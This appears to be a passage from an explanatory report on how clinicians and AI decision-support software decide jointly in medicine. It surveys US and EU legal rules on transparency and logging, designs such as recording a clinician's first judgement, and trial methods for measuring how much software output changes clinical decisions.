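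*The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024) describes a 2021 French law that requires health professionals to inform patients about the use of algorithms trained on large amounts of data, and developers to make how these algorithms work explainable to users. A Texas law that took effect in 2025 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. Neither law guarantees that patients will learn how much the software's output influenced the decision.

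*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist who has a heat map and an 87% probability of cancer but can't tell her patient how the software reached that result. Ankolekar sensibly suggests telling patients what the system recommends, what its confidence means, where it performs poorly and what alternatives they have. The patient might also ask what the radiologist herself thought of the scan, and she can answer more accurately if she formed an opinion before seeing the percentage.

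### American rules

The 21st Century Cures Act exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device only if, among other things, a clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The triage program would probably fail this test, because a nurse sorting patients in a busy department has little time for such a review.

A program that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that nobody can review may therefore reach the ward with FDA clearance, even though software must be reviewable to stay outside the agency's control. The test also depends on whether clinicians can review the software's reasoning, so a program can pass even if they rarely open the explanation, as was the case with clinicians in the British experiment on antibiotics.

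Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record software to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including its purpose, training data and validation results. In December 2025 the responsible office proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider programme of deregulation, but they stay in force unless the office makes the proposal final.

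The same rule comes closer to requiring a record of the joint decision when the software is simpler. For alerts based on fixed rules, the record software must let users give feedback and must be able to export the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. The rule has no matching requirement for predictive models, although their outputs are harder to explain afterwards. Even for alerts, a record of the action taken would not show what the clinician would have done without the alert.

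### European rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers and users of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as most medical decision software does, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These rules improve the conditions for a joint decision, but a nurse who is trained, authorised and aware of automation bias can still follow a wrong label at the end of a night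 shift.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs, which hospitals must keep for at least six months, though a complaint may arrive later. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, the logs must also name the people who checked the result, but the Act does not require this for medical software.

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to covering joint decisions. It lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects her and she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or rights. This right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, although Ankolekar and Desmoulin both describe the Act as giving patients a right to explanation in medicine. A patient in a German emergency department could invoke it against a triage program, but a patient whose mammogram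 was misread with the help of an ordinary diagnostic device generally could not.

A 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Triage software that is also a device may fall into both categories. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would no longer apply directly.

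Patients already have some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and other articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. Most clinical software leaves the formal decision to a clinician, so the decision is not solely automated. Ankolekar points out that the clinician's involvement may therefore weaken the patient's claim to an explanation, although it is meant to protect the patient.

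Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice soften this. In 2023 the court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a loan. In 2025 it held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how their data led to the result, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. A patient could argue by analogy that a triage score was itself the decision because the nurse merely accepted it.

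She would then have to show that the nurse merely accepted it. The record would probably look the same if the nurse had made up her own mind, as with any single case in which clinician and software agree. The claim to an explanation can therefore fail because the joint decision is opaque, even if the hospital could explain the program.

### Which rules reach the joint decision?

| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach the joint decision? |
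|---|---|---|
| FDA's test of independent review | What the software enables a clinician to check | No |
| US rule on health records | Facts about predictive models, and actions after simple alerts | Partly, for simple alerts |
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | Logs, instructions and design for oversight | Indirectly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in a decision | Yes, for uses in Annex III |
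| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with no real human contribution | Only if the clinician's part is negligible |
| English duty of candour | Known facts after a serious incident | Yes, as far as anyone knows them |

None of these rules requires anyone to record what the clinician thought before seeing the output. If the woman with sepsis asked under Article 86 what role the program played, a careful hospital could tell her that the label appeared at 14:03 and that she joined the queue at 14:05. To say more, it would have to guess what the nurse would have done without the label.

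## How can joint decisions be recorded, tested and made easier to follow?

If the triage nurse had typed "routine queue" or "call a doctor" before seeing the label "low risk", the hospital could have told the woman with sepsis much more about why she waited. Researchers have tested several such measures. Some leave a better record of how clinicians reached a decision and others aim to make clinicians think harder, but a measure that does one may do nothing for the other.

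### Writing down a first judgement

The software holds back its output until the clinician has entered a provisional answer, such as "discharge, fairly sure". It stores this answer with the time and doesn't let her edit it. She then sees the output and enters her final decision. Anyone who reads the entries later can see whether she changed her mind, and in which direction.

*From Tool to Teammate* compared one group of doctors' scores before and after they saw a language model's answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Average scores alone would not have shown the 12 cases in which doctors did worse after consulting the model.

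These doctors spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who had the model from the start. The difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, which raised the average to 723 seconds. An extra minute may be worthwhile for a difficult diagnosis but not for every drug alert. Six of 43 doctors did not follow the procedure even in a supervised one-hour session, and a larger share would probably do the same on a busy ward, perhaps by typing anything to make the output appear.

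The doctors who answered first also scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who had the model from the start. The model often repeated their diagnoses back to them, which may explain part of the gap. A hospital could prevent that repetition by storing the doctor's first judgement where the model can't read it.

A harder objection is that recording a first judgement may change the final decision. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) discusses an experiment in which professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own assessments, although the AI was often more accurate. But radiologists can favour their own opinions without writing them down, so the experiment doesn't show how much recording a judgement affects the decision. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of doctors to record a first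 judgement and comparing the two groups' final decisions. In the meantime, a hospital could ask for first judgements in one case in ten, which would limit the drawbacks and still show roughly how often the software's output changes decisions.

*When AI Becomes the First Consultant* compares two approaches for trainees, reasoning before consulting AI and consulting AI first. It describes the supposed effects on their thinking as conceptual, not established.

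### Making clinicians pause or give a reason

Software can also impose a delay, display the question "What else could this be?" or require a written reason before the clinician continues. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. The best evidence from clinics concerns written reasons. In 2016 Daniella Meeker and colleagues reported a trial in 47 American primary care practices. In some of them, a doctor who prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that didn't need one had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Unnecessary prescribing in those practices fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits. It also fell in the comparison practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the requirement accounts for only about 7 of the 18 percentage points.

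That trial asked doctors to justify a prescription, not their response to a diagnosis or a risk score. If software asked for a reason only when clinicians rejected its output, it could encourage them to accept it, because accepting would be quicker. A hospital could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the clinician agreed with the software. The reasons would still be clinicians' own accounts of what influenced them, and such accounts are often inaccurate.

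Software that makes an order harder to place can harm patients. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues tested an almost complete block on ordering warfarin and co-trimoxazole together. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% under the hospitals' usual procedure. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

### Information in place of a recommendation

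The Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project compared six ways of dividing a consultation between a doctor and software. Twenty-one British doctors each held three mock consultations, most with actors as patients (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*). The doctors had to decide whether to start insulin or advise a caesarean section. The researchers had written the software's outputs in advance, and some conflicted with clinical guidance.

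| Role | What the software does |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Recommendation | Recommends a treatment, which the doctor accepts or replaces |
| Information only | Shows relevant facts and risks |
| Information and recommendation | Does both |
| Conversation, then approval | Agrees a decision with the patient, which the doctor approves or rejects |
| Conversation, then consultation | Talks to the patient, then gives the doctor the conversation and a recommendation before she sees the patient |

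The doctors generally preferred the software to give only information. They liked seeing figures such as the risk of a ruptured womb, whereas a recommendation alone made a complicated case look "black and white". When the software and the patient had already agreed on a decision that the doctor could simply approve, every doctor asked to see the patient instead.

All the doctors in the study by Lawton and colleagues expected to be liable if a patient came to harm. Mainly for this reason, the researchers recommend that software should give information without recommendations until product liability law changes. This is sensible advice for protecting doctors, but the study doesn't show that they make better decisions this way. Each doctor tried only three of the six roles, with a different patient each time, and the report does not compare the quality of decisions between roles.

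The preferred role doesn't make the software's influence easier to see either. A figure for the risk of rupture can change a doctor's mind as much as a recommendation can, but it provides no recommended treatment to compare with her decision. The patient may not learn of this influence. The actors said that doctors had mentioned the software in only 12 of 53 consultations, though some of the 53 seem to have involved no software.

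*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes an American experiment that measured the quality of decisions. The 228 critical care physicians who took part each received up to six difficult cases, for which five experts had already rated every possible treatment. The software advised physicians on all but one randomly chosen case each, and the form of the advice depended on their group.

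| What the physician saw | Best treatment chosen | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better when given one recommendation than when given options to avoid, but none of the three kinds of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice. Less directive advice therefore did not have the benefit the researchers expected, though they did not test giving information without mentioning treatments.

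The results for physicians with a recommendation are promising but inconclusive when compared with the 47.1% that physicians achieved unaided. Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that physicians with a recommendation did far better than the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it, but this comparison is less useful because physicians who ignored the recommendation would also have beaten 31.8%.

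The physicians often neither accepted nor ignored a recommendation. When a recommendation was poor, 38.8% of their decisions were one step away from it on a grid of fluid and vasopressor treatments, compared with 25.5% of unaided decisions. This difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, a record of "accepted" or "rejected" would not show it, and the hospital would need to record the treatment itself.

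Decision support software may influence physicians just by mentioning a treatment. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud while they worked on four sepsis cases, one of them without AI. In one case, the patient might have had too much fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) mentioned on the screen, 12 considered giving them and nine did. Only one of the six who had no AI considered them, though these numbers are small. Some of the displays only showed what earlier doctors had done.

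### Showing uncertainty and giving the means to check

Software can show a probability or a range, or decline to answer when it has too little data. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* discusses an experiment in which Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists an AI's probabilities, such as the chance of pneumonia. The researchers found that the AI helped when its predictions were confident and did harm when they were uncertain. Displaying uncertainty is therefore not enough, because a doctor who reads "50%" may still shift her own, better estimate towards it.

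In the think-aloud study, some physicians were reassured that the predicted risk was about the same whichever treatment they chose, and then followed their usual practice. Others were frustrated when the software gave no estimate because fewer than ten of the 100 most similar patients had received the treatment they were considering. Showing no estimate was more honest than showing a guess, but one physician complained that the display "never really provided an answer".

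A link to the original test result or the source of a statistic can be enough to let a doctor check an output. Doctors in Shared CAIRE asked for both the origin of the figures and the guidelines behind them. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements are identical at noon. A model that uses only those measurements gives both patients the same risk score. A graph of the past day beside the score would let a doctor see the difference.

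*Designing for Complementarity* (Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for thyroid disease that offers several such checks without recommending a diagnosis. It shows which measurements most influence the model's prediction, which past patients are similar, and how different measurements would change the prediction. A clinician commented on the prototype during its design. A useful next step would be to test whether doctors catch more errors with it. All these checks take time, and most explanations have done little to help clinicians reject wrong advice.

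### Logging what appeared on the screen

A useful log stores the software version, the output as the clinician saw it, the time it appeared, anything the clinician opened and any later correction. For a chatbot, it also stores the full conversation. Investigators then don't have to reconstruct what the clinician saw from a model that the developer may have replaced.

Logs can reveal faults that scores miss. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that transcripts revealed the model was repeating doctors' diagnoses. It also reports that in 10% of cases in which the doctor answered first, the model failed to display the comparison of their two answers that it was designed to show. But even a complete log can't show whether the software influenced a clinician if the clinician recorded no judgement before seeing its output.

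Managers may also use fuller logs to monitor or blame doctors. If they count how often a doctor disagrees with the software, she may enter a first judgement that she expects it to confirm instead of her own opinion. One physician in the sepsis experiment reported spending more time on the patient because the AI felt like "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". That may be good for the patient, but it also means that being observed can change how doctors decide.

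A hospital could reduce these risks by keeping first judgements out of staff appraisals and analysing them mainly for groups of clinicians. It can't promise complete confidentiality, because a court may order it to disclose the judgements. The record would protect some clinicians. If the triage nurse had first entered "call a doctor", nobody could claim that she had overlooked the woman's confusion.

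### Tests with people outside medicine

Experiments with lay people are easier to run, and several have tested the same measures. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people recruited online to replace ingredients in meals with lower-carbohydrate ones. Some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that showing an AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not make their joint decisions more accurate.

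Checking every output can be discouraging. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people from psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. A clinician might check risk scores near a treatment threshold first, although she would then miss errors far from it.

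In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, members of the public read about fictional consultations. They disliked diagnostic AI, except when the physician formed an independent assessment before looking at the output. This order had less effect on their willingness to follow the physician's advice.

None of the participants in these experiments risked harming a patient or had years of training in the task. The experiments give hospitals good ideas to test, but they can't show how much an idea would help a doctor on a night shift.

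### Four ways to measure influence

| Design | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after reading | Each changed decision and its direction | Some changes are second thoughts |
| Crossover study | The average difference for the same clinicians and cases | People remember cases and are inconsistent |
| Planted errors | How clinicians respond to wrong advice | The errors may be unlike real ones |
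| Random withholding | The average effect in real care | Changes in opposite directions cancel out |

In a **before-and-after reading**, the clinician decides, sees the software's output and decides again. Ideally, a comparison group also decides twice, without seeing any output.

In a **crossover study**, each clinician reads the same cases with and without the software, usually several weeks apart. Half start with the software and half without it, so practice doesn't favour either condition. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, everyone worked unaided first, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. Answers can also change without the software. If a radiologist changes 10% of her answers when she rereads the same scans unaided, a 12% change rate in a crossover study shows little influence from the software in individual cases.

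**Planted errors** in the software's advice let researchers observe what happens when it is wrong, which might otherwise take months. But unless clinicians record a judgement before seeing the advice, researchers can't tell whether the error changed anyone's mind. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes this limitation in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions*, a review of software for examining growths in the wall of the gut, found no study designed to test whether a wrong recommendation could lead clinicians to change a correct reading.

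**Random withholding** means showing clinicians the software's output for only a randomly chosen set of patients, much as patients in a drug trial are randomly assigned to receive the drug. Sivaraman and Levin's team used this design on a small scale, withholding advice on one case per physician.

### One thousand encounters

Suppose an emergency department has 1,000 encounters with patients, and its doctors see a risk score in a random 500 of them. They admit 170 of these patients, or 34%, and 140 of the other 500, or 28%. The score therefore seems to raise admissions by 6 percentage points, or 30 patients. (The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 11.7 points, so even 1,000 encounters leave a lot of uncertainty.)

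This comparison can't show how many decisions changed. The same 6-point difference would appear if the score led to 30 extra admissions and had no other effect, or if doctors sent home all 140 patients they would otherwise have admitted and admitted 170 others, which would make 310 changed decisions.

Now suppose the doctors also recorded a first judgement for the 500 patients whose scores they saw.

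| First judgement | Finally admitted | Finally sent home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| Send home | 45 | 315 | 360 |
| Total | 170 | 330 | 500 |

Doctors changed 45 decisions towards admission and 15 towards discharge. The net change of 30 matches the 6-point difference, but doctors changed 60 decisions in all, or 12% of the total. A manager who saw only the average might plan for 30 more beds and never look at the 15 patients whom doctors first wanted to admit but then sent home.

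Doctors might have made some of the 60 changes without seeing the score. If doctors in the group without scores also decide twice, and change 10 decisions in each direction, the best estimate is that the score accounts for about 35 changes towards admission and 5 towards discharge. The net effect is still 30 more admissions. Nobody can tell which particular changes the score caused, and the hospital would have to follow the patients to learn whether the changes helped them.

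### When would withholding be unethical?

Researchers often don't know whether an output helps patients, which can justify withholding it in a trial. In 2021 Perry Wilson and colleagues reported a trial in which six American hospitals randomly showed or withheld alerts for acute kidney injury in 6,030 patients. The alerts did not reduce the combined rate of worsening injury, dialysis and death. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. The cause of this difference is unclear, but withholding the alerts evidently did not leave patients worse off.

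Withholding an output is unethical when good evidence shows that it prevents serious harm and staff have no equally good substitute. For example, a hospital should not hide a warning about a patient's penicillin allergy to measure how many doctors would have remembered it. Withholding can also be dangerous where staff depend on the software, because a nurse who expects alerts may assume that a patient without one is fine. In that case, the screen should show that no score is available for this patient.

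A hospital can show clinicians all very high scores and randomise whether they see the rest, though this would not measure the effect of withholding the most urgent warnings. It can also introduce the software ward by ward in random order until every ward has it. If even a short delay is unsafe, researchers can use simulated patients or old cases. They can also use these to study planted errors, since deliberately giving a doctor wrong advice about a real patient would be very hard to justify.

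### What should studies disclose?

Reporting guidelines are checklists that many medical journals ask researchers to follow. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials of AI, DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early studies of AI decision support in clinical practice, and CHART (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Several of their items concern the clinician and the software together.

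| What researchers should report | Guideline |
|---|---|
| The software version | CONSORT-AI |
| How people handled the input, and what expertise they needed | CONSORT-AI |
| How the output contributed to decisions | CONSORT-AI |
| How users learned the system, and whether they used it as intended | DECIDE-AI |
| How often users agreed with it, why they departed from it and whether they changed their minds | DECIDE-AI |
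| The exact model and the wording of the questions | CHART |

TRIPOD+AI (2024), the reporting guideline for prediction models, deals mainly with how researchers built and tested the model. A study can follow it closely and still include almost nothing about what clinicians did with the predictions.

DECIDE-AI comes closest to covering the software's influence on clinicians, but it requires studies to report changes of mind only where applicable, and a study that didn't record first judgements has none to report. A study can also easily satisfy CONSORT-AI's item on decisions with a general description. The emergency department could describe its screen, name the software version and report the 6-point rise in admissions without mentioning that doctors had changed 60 decisions.
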